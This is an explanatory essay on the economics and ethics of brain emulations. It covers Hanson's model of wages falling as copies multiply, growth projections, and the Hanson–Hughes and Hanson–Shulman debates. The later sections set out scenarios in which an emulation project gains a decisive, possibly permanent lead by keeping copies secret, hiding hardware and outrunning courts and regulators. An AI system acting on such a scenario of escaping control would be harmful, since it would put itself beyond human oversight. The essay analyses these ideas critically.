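# Political Economy of Brain Emulations: Control by One Group, Emulated Servitude and Pre-emptive Attack

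## What a brain emulation is, and what copying a worker would change

A brain emulation is a hypothetical computer model of a particular person's brain, accurate enough to think, remember and work as that person would. Older texts call such a model an "upload" or an "em", and engineers call the project of building one "whole brain emulation". As of October 2026, nobody has emulated a human brain, and the Allen Institute estimates in *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that doing so is a few decades away.

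Economists, philosophers and researchers on catastrophic risk have argued since 1994 about what emulated workers would do to wages, law and the balance of power. They start from the premise that an emulation is both a skilled worker and a computer file that people can copy. They ask whether control of the copies would concentrate power in one group, what would happen to emulations run under someone else's control, and whether rivals would attack that group before it grew too strong.

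### Scan, model, run

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divides emulation into three steps. First, technicians would preserve a brain chemically, cut it into pieces a microscope can handle and image every piece. The specialists the institute convened in 2007 mostly settled on a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, fine enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres. The original brain would very probably not survive. Second, software would trace the cells in the images, find the synapses (the junctions where one cell signals to another), sort the cells by type and estimate how each one responds to its neighbours. Third, a computer would run the resulting model, repeatedly calculating each part's next state from the current state of every part, while simpler models supply a body and surroundings.

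Emulating a brain would not require anyone to know how the brain as a whole produces a thought. Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, built his case on this point. Hanson, an AI researcher who later became an economist, compared emulation to porting, which means moving software to a new machine. A programmer who knows the language of an old payroll program can port it line by line without knowing why it calculates overtime as it does. Hanson argued that, in the same way, good enough models of small brain units (synapses, cells or clusters of cells), connected as in the original, should behave as the whole person does, even if their builders don't understand the brain's larger organisation. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, likewise described emulation as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it". For this reason, Hanson thought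 that emulations might arrive before anyone could design a human-level artificial intelligence from scratch, and his economics assumes that order.

Sandberg and Bostrom are a little more cautious, because researchers would need some understanding of brain function to know which data to collect and to test the result. The approach also assumes what they call scale separation, which means that finer detail stops mattering below some level. Ordinary computers have this property, so a programmer can emulate an old machine by reproducing its bits without modelling the currents in its chips. Turbulent fluids lack it, and Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains lack it too. Most of the 2007 specialists guessed that the cut-off lies somewhere between networks of firing neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them.

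Emulation is also a stricter standard than simulation. A brain in state x(t) that receives input I moves to state x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output, which is speech and movement, is O(t) = g(x(t)). A model simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, its outputs match the brain's within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if its internal states also change according to f, allowing for relabelling. Even simulation is unachievable in the strict sense, since brains are probably chaotic and small differences at the start grow until the outputs no longer match. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest accepting an error smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the emulation does something the original might well have done.

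An employer would notice the difference between a brain emulation and a language model that imitates a person. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could reproduce the diarist's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent something, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain. An emulation would recall the memory or report that there was none.

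### One lawyer, a thousand copies

Hanson's example of a copied worker is a contract lawyer. Suppose she already runs as an emulation, and a firm wants to check 10,000 contracts before a merger. At ten a day, the job would take her 1,000 working days, or about four years.

Emulation would make a skilled worker as easy to install as software. A hospital that loses a surgeon now waits years for another to finish training, but it could install an emulated surgeon the same afternoon. A law firm could make a thousand copies of a lawyer in the morning, each with her training and memories up to that moment, and have its contracts finished by evening. The copies would also share her blind spots, so if she tends to misread a certain clause, they all would. Hanson expected this sameness to hurt copies in trades where creativity is prized and to help them in trades like contract law, where a large number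 of standardised workers could build a reputation.

Copying also changes what she earns. In Hanson's set-up, the original keeps her job, her spouse and her paintings, while a copy starts from scratch and may owe a loan for her hardware. A copy can accept this if her fees cover the loan, her running cost (the cost per unit of time of the hardware, power and bandwidth needed to run her) and whatever else she needs to think life worth living. As long as contract work pays more than that, it makes sense to add another copy. Hanson concluded that fees would fall to near the lowest amount that any one such lawyer would accept, and that copies of that lawyer would then make up a large share of all contract lawyers. Human lawyers who never agreed to any copying would face the same fees.

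Existing law doesn't clearly settle how to treat a thousand people who all remember signing the same contract. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg asked whether the contract would bind every copy, what would happen to a marriage, whether each copy would be responsible for what the original did before the copying, and how to allocate votes when people can gain more by copying themselves. As a partial answer on crime, Hanson suggested that courts could hold every copy responsible for the acts of any one, punish with fines where possible, and leave the copies to insure against each other's misdeeds. Later writers call all the emulations copied from one person a clan.

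Running an emulation on faster hardware would speed up its mind. In one of Hanson's illustrations, an emulation runs about 260 times as fast as a human. At that rate, a single copy of the lawyer would finish the four years of contracts in between five and six days and gain four years' experience, whereas each of the thousand copies gained only one day's. She would experience an hour's wait for an opposing lawyer's reply as almost eleven days, and a one-year ban on working for a competitor as 260 years. Because very fast emulations would spend so much time waiting for slower co-workers, Hanson doubted that the extra speed would repay the cost of the hardware while most co-workers were human. Clients pay for finished contracts, so the lawyer would earn more per calendar week, but her hardware bill would also rise, and she might be no better off per week of her own time.

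A saved state is a stored record of an emulation at one moment, from which somebody can restart or copy her. Resetting her means ending the running emulation and starting again from an earlier saved state, so that she loses what she learned since. The firm might save the lawyer on a Monday morning, rested and fresh from a course on merger law, and start every day's copies from that state. The copies would start each day rested, and each reset would wipe the client's secrets from their memory, but they would never improve. The firm could also make her a pay offer, note her refusal, reset her and try again until it found the lowest figure she would take, and each time she would think the negotiation had just begun. Hanson mentioned a worse use, in which somebody tries to change an emulation's values with the equivalent of drugs or even torture, and reruns the experiment each time from an identical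 starting point. He did not advocate it, but he thought that if it worked, someone would probably do it. A court would have to decide whether a promise binds a lawyer who cannot remember making it and, as Sandberg asked, whether an inactive backup owns a share of the original's property.

Hanson called deletion "eviction", but while an evicted tenant can look for another flat, an emulation who cannot pay for her hardware stops existing unless someone stores her state. By evening the firm has a thousand copies and no more contracts, and running them longer costs money. It could find them other work or pause them and keep their saved states, but deletion is cheapest. Hanson thought some people would dread this as death, while others would think of it as they think of a party they were too drunk to remember, since they would lose only the experiences since the last copying. Sandberg similarly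 described "partial deaths" that do not seem as bad as ordinary death.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), wrote that deleting the last copy of an emulated brain revolts him. He opposes any irreversible destruction of thoughts, perspectives or ideas, except possibly by their owner. By that standard, deleting one of the lawyer's copies as soon as it is made destroys nothing, but deleting it at six in the evening destroys a day of its thoughts. Each such loss is small, though the firm would inflict it a thousand times.

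In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) warned that anyone with access to the system could erase or change an emulation, or copy it without its knowledge. Hanson had imagined pirates stealing an emulation and torturing millions of illicit copies into slave labour in hidden places. Sandberg proposed strict privacy protection, and legal protection or ownership of the hardware emulations run on, since it is in a sense their body. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, the philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski (2022) doubts that this would be enough, because the officials enforcing such laws would be as open to temptation as the people they policed.

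### Behaviour and experience

The wage argument holds whether or not the lawyer feels anything, because her client wants a sound contract and her lender wants repayment. In their criteria for success, Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that can do every task in some normally human job from one that has the kind of conscious experience the original person would have had. In their view, doing the job requires no strong metaphysical assumption, but conscious experience requires multiple realisability, the thesis that different physical materials, such as cells and chips, can produce the same mental state. An Effective Altruism Forum essay, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, leaves consciousness out of its definition and counts as an emulation any program that behaves "truly as a human", even over long periods.

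Most of the moral arguments do depend on whether emulations have experiences. If the thousand copies feel nothing, deleting them in the evening does them no harm. Hanson observed that an emulation must act as if it feels, since it acts as the original brain would, and he expected this to convince many people that it does feel. He may well be right about public opinion, but the behavior cannot settle whether emulations feel, because a copy that felt nothing would act the same way.

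In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, the median of 66 answers was a 90% probability that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle. A particular emulation could still lack it. Chomanski reports Eric Mandelbaum's objection that consciousness may depend on the specific hardware of neurons, for instance on the way they pass information between electrical and chemical form. If so, a model would have to copy the brain in much finer detail to have a chance of being conscious, and an emulation good enough for contract law might not be conscious.

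Sandberg responds to this uncertainty with the principle of assuming the most, under which people should assume that an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. If pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, then so is pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail, and researchers should supply virtual painkillers or leave the pain system out of the model. He thinks even someone who doubts that emulated people feel should treat them with the same caution. In Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain*, he was more tentative and said only that this would "perhaps" be best.

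The principle rests on a judgement that being cruel to a person in a thousand copies would be a worse mistake than wasting kindness on software, not on evidence that emulations feel. A firm that follows the principle has to pay to keep its copies running or to store them, and it competes for clients with firms that delete theirs every evening.

### Control, servitude and attack

A law office staffed by a thousand copies of one lawyer would mainly be a problem for other lawyers, but a ministry or army staffed that way would be a problem for everyone. In this debate, group control means one group's power to decide what a large body of emulated workers, officials or soldiers does. A ruler ordinarily depends on people who may refuse an order, and copies of one obedient person might end that dependence. People dispute whether the copies would stay obedient, and whether any group could get far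 enough ahead before others had emulations of their own. Even a single emulation might be dangerous. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes an uploaded human who has become very powerful through fast, self-modified thinking and is cut off from the rest of humanity.

An emulation in servitude is non-autonomous, meaning that she does not decide whether she is run, paused, copied, altered or deleted, even if her owner is kind and her work is interesting. Chomanski bases his account of her position on the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, who holds that one person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish, can get it only from him, and he is free to withhold it. An emulation who depends on a sole owner's computer for running time fits that description closely. She would be less vulnerable if she could move between several independent hosts.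 Servitude and group control can each exist without the other. A clan that owned its own hardware might dominate a country where no emulation is in servitude, or ten thousand small firms might each own a few emulated workers without any group controlling the country.

Rivals who expect one group to gain this kind of power have a reason to strike early. A state makes a preventive attack because it expects the other side to grow stronger, and a pre-emptive attack, in the strict sense, because it expects to be attacked soon. Writers on emulation often use "pre-emptive" for both, but they mostly describe fear of a rival's future strength. In 1994, Hanson saw no clear military implications in emulation beyond the speed of the transition and the general risks of change. But a country that can copy soldiers needs only hardware to enlarge its army, rather than the twenty years or so it takes to raise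 a new generation, so a rival might have very little time to decide whether to attack.

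## 1994–2007: Hanson's economy of copied workers

Hanson wrote *If Uploads Come First* over the Christmas break of 1993, halfway through his first year as a graduate student in economics. He thought that people who speculated about future technology usually knew physics, biology or psychology but little social science, and he wanted to work out how supply and demand would apply to workers whom anyone could copy. He recounted this in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), where he also explained his method. An economist starts with a simple, lightly regulated market, the easiest case to analyse, and then adds laws and taxes to see what changes.

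### Why copying drives wages down

In the 1994 essay, the contract lawyer doesn't care either way about having more people like herself around, so she agrees to a copy whenever its life would be worth living. Let w be the hourly wage the copy can expect, r her running cost, d the repayment on her loan, and m the least she needs on top of these. The lawyer agrees if

w ≥ r + m + d

Hanson gave no dollar figures for this, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose contract lawyers charge 50 dollars an hour. Running an emulation costs 5 dollars an hour, including rent on the hardware, and it costs another 3 to repay the loan that covered the copying and a few weeks' upkeep while the copy looked for clients. Three emulated lawyers are equally good at the work, but they want 20, 12 and 2 dollars an hour to live on, so the lowest fees they will accept are 28, 20 and 10 dollars. At 50 dollars,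 all three agree to be copied. The copies compete for clients, and fees fall. The first lawyer stops agreeing below 28 dollars and the second below 20, but the third keeps agreeing until fees fall to 10 dollars.

Hanson noted in one footnote that clients compare the wage per contract, so a lawyer who wants 15 dollars an hour but reads twice as fast undercuts one who accepts 10. In another, he noted that there must be enough emulations willing to copy themselves that they can't conspire to keep fees up. Hanson allowed that a clan with costly training might decide centrally how many copies to make, and then charge well above cost, as software firms do. That would last only as long as the trade was hard to learn, because other emulations would borrow money to train for any trade that paid enough. Hanson (2012) added in a conference talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, that if some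 emulations let anybody copy them for the price of the hardware, a client will pay a better lawyer extra only for the amount by which she is better.

Suppose that clients in one city spend 50,000 dollars an hour on contract law, even as fees fall. At 50 dollars an hour, they employ 1,000 human lawyers. At 10 dollars, they employ 5,000 emulations, all of whom may be copies of one woman. The human lawyers can't live in the city on 10 dollars an hour, so they have to leave the trade.

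Her clients get five times as much legal work for their money. Of the 50,000 dollars that human lawyers used to receive, 25,000 now goes to the suppliers of hardware, power and bandwidth, 15,000 goes to lenders, and the copies have 10,000 left to live on. Each copy has 2 dollars an hour, less than any lawyer in the city had before, though the clan as a whole has a good income. The most-copied lawyer gains only because she prefers many poorer copies to one richer self. Hanson compared her to parents who give up a life of leisure to have children.

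Hanson expected the change to take longer in some trades than in others. Early emulations would lack good bodies, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. Newcomers to most jobs learn mainly by watching their colleagues, which limits how fast an office can absorb them. He also expected cheap emulations to use fewer computer tools, because a firm that can hire another lawyer for 10 dollars an hour has less reason to buy software that saves lawyers time.

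### Why a few willing people would become the workforce

People content with 2 dollars an hour may be very rare. Hanson agreed that few people who would make productive emulations would work for subsistence wages, and that this would stop the fall in wages if people's values stayed the same. But he thought values would change, because copying brings back natural selection.

Selection of values is slow among ordinary humans. The Hutterites, an American religious group, averaged nine children per family for a century and are still a small minority. Children also pick up values from people other than their parents. A copy starts with exactly the values of her original, and the number of copies can grow as fast as factories can build the hardware and lenders will finance it.

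One emulated person who accepts the 10-dollar fee could outnumber 999 others who have stopped copying. If her copies double every month, they make up just over half of the workforce after ten months and 99.9% after twenty. Nobody has to be persuaded to work for less, because people who refuse low pay stop copying themselves.

Lenders would speed this up by choosing borrowers in advance. If fees look likely to drop to 15 dollars, a lender can predict that copies of the first two lawyers will not think life worth living at that wage, while each copy of the third will have 5 dollars to spare. A prudent lender therefore lends to the third lawyer from the start and looks for more people like her. Hanson thought investors would seek out "the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values".

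Hanson expected selection, over many rounds of copying, to favour whatever gives a line of copies the highest long-term return on its investments, including investments in skill and rest. He did not expect it to favour poverty as such. Emulations who dislike copying would become less common. Those who copy themselves for company would be numerous for a while, but they would own very little and eventually decline too. Selection would also favour people who see deletion as losing an evening rather than as dying, because they would take profitable risks that others refuse. Almost nobody would raise children, because firms could copy trained adults instead. In the 2007 exchange, Hanson added that there might be far more emulated men than women, because men dominate the highest levels of achievement, from which he expected firms to choose. By 2012 he said only that the new economy might have more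 demand for one sex than the other.

Wages would stop falling when almost no capable emulation thought copies worth making, or when poorer living conditions made workers so much less productive that their wages could not cover even their reduced living costs. Hanson expected values to change quickly enough that the second limit might be the one that determined wages. But he thought copies would resist becoming identical, and that someone with a million copies would try hard to differ from the others.

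Hanson wrote that "billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads" might fill almost every kind of job. This could happen if scanning a brain costs far more than copying an emulation, or if hardware is so cheap that the first emulations run very fast. In either case, these emulations would have more experience, lower costs and a proven record. He thought delaying the technology would increase their advantage. In the 2012 talk he guessed that most emulations might come from about 300 humans. He described a meeting attended by one of seven trillion Georges, where everybody already knows George's history and tastes even if they have never met this copy.

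I would be wrong to treat these figures as results of the wage model.

The model implies that the cheapest capable emulation wins each trade, but there are thousands of trades, and creative ones suffer when workers are too alike. The workforce would come from a few dozen people only if retraining a pioneer always cost less than scanning a specialist. If scanning became cheap, each trade might have its own favourite, and the workforce could come from many thousands of originals, still a tiny and unusual sample of humanity.

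### How fast the economy would grow

Hanson announced a formal growth model in a mailing-list post, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998). The later version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, covers any machine able to replace a human worker, with emulation as one route to it. Its core is a standard production equation:

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If α is 0.25, for example, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.25%. Hanson changes the standard model by letting L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines that can replace it. U is zero while such machines cost too much.

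Once machine workers are worth building, investors can put money into either them or ordinary computers, and competition makes the two equally profitable. Wages therefore fall along with computer prices. If those prices halve every two years, a human or machine worker who earns 10 dollars an hour now will earn 5 in two years.

For steady growth, the equation becomes

g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

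where a is the growth rate of general technology, h that of the human population, and p the rate at which computer prices fall. When machines take over human work, α drops to zero in this formula and its old value joins γ. The supply of labour then depends on how cheap computers are, rather than on how many people there are. Hanson set β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, with technology improving by 1% a year, population growing by 1.5% and computer prices halving every two years, which is a continuous fall of about 35% a year. The table gives his results, along with what his formula yields for other price trends.

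| Case | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No machine workers, computer prices halve every 2 years | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machine workers, prices halve every 2 years | 45% | 18 months |
| Same, but some jobs stay human | 31% | 27 months |
| Machine workers, prices halve every 4 years | 25% | 34 months |
| No machine workers, prices constant | 2.9% | 24 years |
| Machine workers, prices constant | 4.3% | 16 years |

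Hanson attributed the faster growth to his assumptions that computers improve faster than other technology and that employers can add machine workers as fast as they like. Based on the table, the first assumption appears to matter more. With constant computer prices, replacing human labour raises growth only from 2.9% to 4.3%, which is about the rate his example economy already had. Almost all of the jump to 45% comes from tying the cost of a worker to the falling price of computers.

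Hanson called his estimates conservative because he assumed diminishing returns and a fixed pace of invention. When he let technology improve with production experience, a drop in the human share of labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 no steady growth rate existed. A result this sensitive to the labour share is a poor basis for a forecast, and he relied on the version without this learning effect. In another variation, machines take over jobs one by one, starting where humans have the least advantage. Human wages then rise for a long time before they fall, because cheap machines in some jobs make the remaining human jobs more valuable. Wages can keep rising if customers continue to pay for something only humans offer, such as the status of having a human waiter.

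The model also favours fast growth by assuming that new capital is ready for use as soon as somebody pays for it and never wears out. In practice, power stations and chip factories take years to build, and a shortage of either would limit the number of machine workers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour. It also concluded that high confidence in such growth is unwarranted, partly because of these physical bottlenecks and partly because nobody knows how strict government regulation would be.

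The dates were even less reliable. In the growth paper, Hanson cited his own projection from historical trends, which gave a median date of around 2025 for the world economy to start doubling every year or two. His June 1998 essay, as he summarises it in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, put the shift about a century and a half away. The shift did not happen in 2025. That counts against the projection, but it doesn't test the growth model, which describes an economy where machines can already do most human jobs.

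### Who owns the machines

In Hanson's scenario, total wealth rises while wages collapse, so a person's fortunes depend on what she owns. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he expected the wealth of those who own land, or firms that build or supply the machines, to grow about as fast as the economy. He also thought wages would collapse whether the workers were legally slaves, debtors or free. In an Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan restated his agreement with Hanson that the wages of both humans and machines would fall to subsistence, but humans would consume well above that level.

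Under Hanson's growth figures, a person could become much richer or much poorer, depending on how much of their income comes from wages. Three people might each have 40,000 dollars a year when machine workers first become competitive: a bookkeeper who gets it all from wages, a shopkeeper who gets half from wages and half from shares, and a landlord who gets it all from property. After three years the economy is four times as large and wages have fallen by nearly two-thirds. If income from property and shares grows as fast as the economy, the landlord has 160,000 dollars, the shopkeeper about 87,000 and the bookkeeper about 14,000. The bookkeeper can no longer pay her rent, although the average income of the three has more than doubled.

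Hanson advised the bookkeeper to diversify by buying mutual funds and real estate, including shares in firms that lend to emulations. If she had no savings, he suggested she look for ways to sell part of her future wages in exchange for shares. This could work while emulation is a remote possibility, but once investors expect it, they will offer very little for those wages. Hanson saw other obstacles too. Tax laws encourage people to put most of their money into a house, and those who fail to diversify may later demand that politicians repair the mistake.

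For that case he proposed taxing emulations and their copies and giving the money to the people who would otherwise lose. He preferred this to a ban because, without a world government, some other country would develop emulation anyway, and because total wealth would still grow faster than without emulations. He noted in a footnote that, counted per copy, the policy would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

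In the city with 5,000 emulated lawyers, a tax of 10 dollars an hour on each copy would raise the lowest acceptable fee from 10 dollars to 20. If clients still spent 50,000 dollars an hour, they would employ 2,500 copies, and the tax would bring in 25,000 dollars an hour, or 25 dollars for each of the 1,000 displaced humans. Each remaining copy would still have her 2 dollars. The losers would be the clients, who would get half as much legal work as without the tax, and the 2,500 copies who would never be made. The displaced lawyers would get back half of what they used to earn, and the other half would have to come from clients, landlords and others who gained.

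Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, later used formal models to find that, under plausible conditions, taxes that do not distort the economy can compensate the losers even where machines come to dominate human labour. This supports Hanson's claim that almost everyone could be better off, but it does not show that governments would collect such taxes. Hanson wrote that political systems had often failed to find deals of this kind and could well fail again.

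### The argument with Hughes

James Hughes, a bioethicist, called the scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). Hanson read the passage in 2006 and replied on a transhumanist mailing list. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which Hughes edited, published the exchange the next year. Much of it concerns what Hanson had meant. He objected that he had forecast low wages without celebrating them, and had never predicted a ruling elite. Hughes answered that an author who describes mass unemployment and barely mentions government is taking a side.

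The underlying disagreement was about whether law could keep wages up. Hughes's best argument was that societies already decide what kinds of competition they allow. When governments sent children to school instead of the fields, they removed an economic reason for having children, and few people regret it. In the same way, a legislature could limit copying, cap the working week at 50 hours, and reserve 30% of every emulation's computing time for its own use. Employers would then have less reason to select for tireless and obedient workers. Hughes also wanted a basic income, because people who live on a few dollars a day have no shares to protect them and little reason to trust promises that everyone will gain.

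Hanson replied with an example about enforcement. Suppose it costs $1 a year to run an emulation, and the law sets a minimum wage of $100 a year. An emulation wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. Paying them the minimum wage would cost him $1,000,000 a year, while secretly running 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers. His copies would be unlikely to report him. To stop him, inspectors would have to check every computer that could run an emulation efficiently, or estimate how many workers each product must have required. They would have to do this worldwide, since he could otherwise move to a country without the law. Hanson doubted that any regulation could hold wages above ten times their unregulated level.

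Hughes had already argued that cheaper surveillance might make enforcement affordable. He pointed out that Connecticut could catch every speeding driver if each car carried a tracker, and that voters would then have to decide whether they wanted the speed limit enforced. But John's case is harder to police than speeding, because his copies are inside a machine and all of them want to keep the secret.

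The example is a strong objection to minimum wages and limits on copying, but a much weaker one to a basic income, which a government could fund by taxing land or large shareholdings without finding John's computers. It also counts against Hanson's own 1994 proposal, since a tax on each copy gives John the same reason to hide his copies.

Hanson also pressed Hughes to say who the poor would be. The copies with 2 dollars an hour are the poorest people in the city if counted individually, but their clan is one of its richest families. Unemployed humans might have more money than any copy but less relative to their cost of living, and Hanson thought they had a weaker claim to help if they could become emulations and refused. Hughes first replied that "Rich to Poor will do nicely", but later conceded that deciding whether to treat a clan as one very rich individual or a vast number of very poor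 ones would be a serious problem. He suggested that a legislature might need two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies.

Hanson and Hughes differed most deeply over people who do not yet exist. Any law that greatly raised emulations' wages would prevent most emulations from existing. Hughes thought this would wrong no one, because he believed only existing people have rights. Hanson thought creating a life worth living is good, so preventing vast numbers of such lives counts against the law, though not necessarily decisively. Someone who shares Hughes's view can accept all of Hanson's wage model and still want strict limits on copying.

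They did agree that a minimum wage for emulations would need global governance. In his closing remarks, Hughes recommended an essay by Nick Bostrom, who had proposed restraining this kind of competition through a "singleton", his term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that no rival can challenge. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or even a shared moral code. Hughes doubted that the public would welcome most of these, and earlier in the exchange he had insisted that people be able to control and replace any such authority.

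## 2008–2013: How far ahead the first group to run emulations could get

Hanson's wage model assumes that many firms and lenders compete to run copies, but for a time after the first emulation works, only one group may be able to run any. If rivals catch up within months, that group makes a fortune and then has to compete like everyone else, but rivals may never catch up if the group can fit decades of work into those months.

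On 22 November 2008, the blog Overcoming Bias published three posts that disagree about how far ahead the first group to run emulations could get. They belong to a longer debate about "foom", slang for an AI project that improves itself so fast that nobody else can keep up. According to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the debate was mainly between Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued over the same themes in person in June 2011.

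### The race to build one

*Emulations Go Foom* (Hanson, 2008) began with investors deciding whether to back a project with a 1% chance of success. Hanson thought such a project might be worth a trillion dollars to society, which implies a working emulation would be worth at least 100 trillion. But investors would collect only a small part of that value, and nobody who controls a trillion dollars would believe the engineers. Once an attempt cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try. If 36 groups each had an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 30%.

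Hanson found it hard to see how the first group could be much more than a year ahead. He couldn't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he expected rivals to be working on something similar already, and news of even a very expensive success would bring them enormous sums.

To stay ahead, the first group to run an emulation would also have to lead at each later stage. Its first emulation might cost more to run than any human earns, so the group would simplify the model, checking each time that the emulation stayed sane, until running it cost less than the wage in some profession. The group would then need regulators to approve the product, which could take months or years, and customers to reorganise their offices around it. A different group might come first at each stage, because success would depend on thousands of small improvements and on good relations with suppliers.

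In *Billion Dollar Bots*, the economist James Miller (2008) expected the world to have years of warning. A group with 300 million dollars to spend on hardware could rent computers at off-peak times instead of buying them. It would then have about 3 billion dollars' worth of machines for the thousand hours it needed to prove that its emulation worked. Miller guessed that the emulation might think at a tenth of human speed, so it would get only a hundred hours of thought done in that time. No client would hire it. But everyone would know that computers were getting cheaper, and Miller suspected that governments would then devote trillions of dollars to emulation projects. He feared that the American and Chinese militaries would each take huge risks with safety to win, even though both would prefer that everyone slow down.

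Carl Shulman (2008), in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, focused more on the point at which a project can run an emulated engineer for less than a human engineer's salary. Until then, the project can improve its software only as fast as it can hire and train people. After that, it can run an emulated engineer at high speed while she studies an unfamiliar field, and make as many copies of her as its computers can hold. Hanson's year might then be long enough for the leader to get permanently ahead.

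### How copies could stretch a lead

Shulman described the process with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years that people have spent on improving emulations. The hardware base, h, is the amount of computing power the project has. Efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it rises with knowledge. With h fixed in the short run,

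ds/dt = h · e(s)

The project gains knowledge at a rate equal to the number of researchers it can run, and new knowledge lets it run more of them.

Shulman put no numbers into this, but an example shows why he cared so much about hardware. Suppose 2,000 engineers worked for five years on the first emulation, so s is 10,000 researcher-years, and the project has enough hardware to run 2,000 emulated engineers. If efficiency rises in proportion to knowledge, it doubles about every three and a half years. If a government then gives the project enough hardware for two million copies, efficiency doubles about every 30 hours.

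That is a generous assumption, because easy improvements usually come first. Suppose instead that efficiency rises with the square root of knowledge, so that doubling efficiency takes four times the knowledge. The first doubling takes ten years with 2,000 copies but less than four days with two million. Each later doubling takes twice as long as the one before, but efficiency still rises 64-fold in under eight months, well within Hanson's year.

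Shulman claimed that a tenfold increase in hardware could turn steady growth into "an immediate explosion", but the equation doesn't imply that by itself. Ten times the hardware makes everything happen ten times as fast, and growth speeds up further only if efficiency rises more than in proportion to knowledge. The equation also leaves out testing. If the engineers need a week to find out whether a modified emulation stays sane, two million engineers would wait as long as 2,000, unless the test copy runs faster.

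Efficiency gains may also be limited. Hanson expected the project to improve efficiency by several orders of magnitude easily and then struggle to improve it further. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could get even that far without understanding the software well enough to write an AI from scratch. Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably contain far more detail than it needed, so engineers could make it much more efficient just by leaving things out.

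Shulman thought a national government's server farms could run "many millions" of copies immediately, since each would cost less than a well-paid human. But at $100,000 a year per copy, ten million copies would use a trillion dollars' worth of computing a year. So the claim assumes either that the country has enormous server farms or that the project has already made its emulations much cheaper than the people they replace.

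In the comments, Hanson objected that a group with an advantage at making emulations won't necessarily have one at making them cheaper. Suppose an emulated engineer costs 5 dollars an hour to run and clients will pay 50 for her. Every hour she spends on the group's own research costs it 50 dollars in lost fees, which is what a rival would pay to hire her. The group is therefore richer than its rivals without having cheaper research. Miller added that a rival with good long-term prospects could borrow all the money it needed.

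The objection works if the leader hires out its engineers to anyone who pays. Shulman answered that the leader would do better to keep them to itself for a while, because selling the technology early would mean losing sole control of it. Yudkowsky pointed out that many software companies already keep their code private and sell only what they make with it. A leader with two million engineers couldn't hire them all out at $50 an hour, because so many would push the fee down. Most of them might earn more for the group by doing its research. As for borrowing, Shulman noted that lenders need to believe that courts can make the borrower repay, and they might not believe this of a firm about to become more powerful than the courts.

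### Theft, seizure and the winner's share

Hanson's prediction of a short lead depends on secrets getting out. He thought humans left chimpanzees so far behind because chimpanzees could not copy human innovations. Farmers and industrialists had far smaller leads over their neighbours, who could watch and imitate them. He expected emulation projects to leak too, especially once they started selling.

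Shulman replied that organisations commonly keep technical secrets for at least a few months, which may be long enough for a fast project. He thought the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union because many of its scientists supported Communism, and that it kept its secrets better from Nazi spies. A project that chose its staff for loyalty might leak less, and its emulated staff would be copies of people it had already vetted.

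A project could also earn money without releasing its software, by selling products from which rivals could learn nothing about how to make emulations. In Shulman's post, sped-up emulations write music, books and computer games, which an existing company sells online without revealing who made them.

The emulations themselves might be awkward to steal. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a model of every nerve cell's electrical behaviour would take up about 10,000 terabytes, which would take about three months to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. But a rival that learned how to turn a scan into a working model would not need to steal an emulation, and engineers who resign take much of that knowledge with them.

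Shulman expected governments to seize any private project as soon as they learned that it had cheap emulations. He thought they were more likely to let private citizens own nuclear missiles than to leave such a technology in private hands. In his view, emulation would push wages below what humans can live on, upset the military balance and force democracies to decide whether copies could vote. Hanson saw no special reason for seizure. He argued that nuclear weapons are only good for war, whereas emulation lowers costs, so countries would adopt it as they adopt other cheaper ways of working.

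Shulman is more convincing about why governments would want to take over the project. A president whose voters were about to lose their jobs would have a reason to step in even if she wasn't thinking about war. It's less clear that seizure would lengthen the project's lead. The state could supply far more computers, but it would also bring in officials, contractors and generals, and foreign governments would notice that a country had suddenly taken over its server farms. Shulman imagined a firm trying to avoid seizure by secretly asking a few dozen billionaires and chief executives for computing time, but the more hardware the firm used, the harder it would be to hide.

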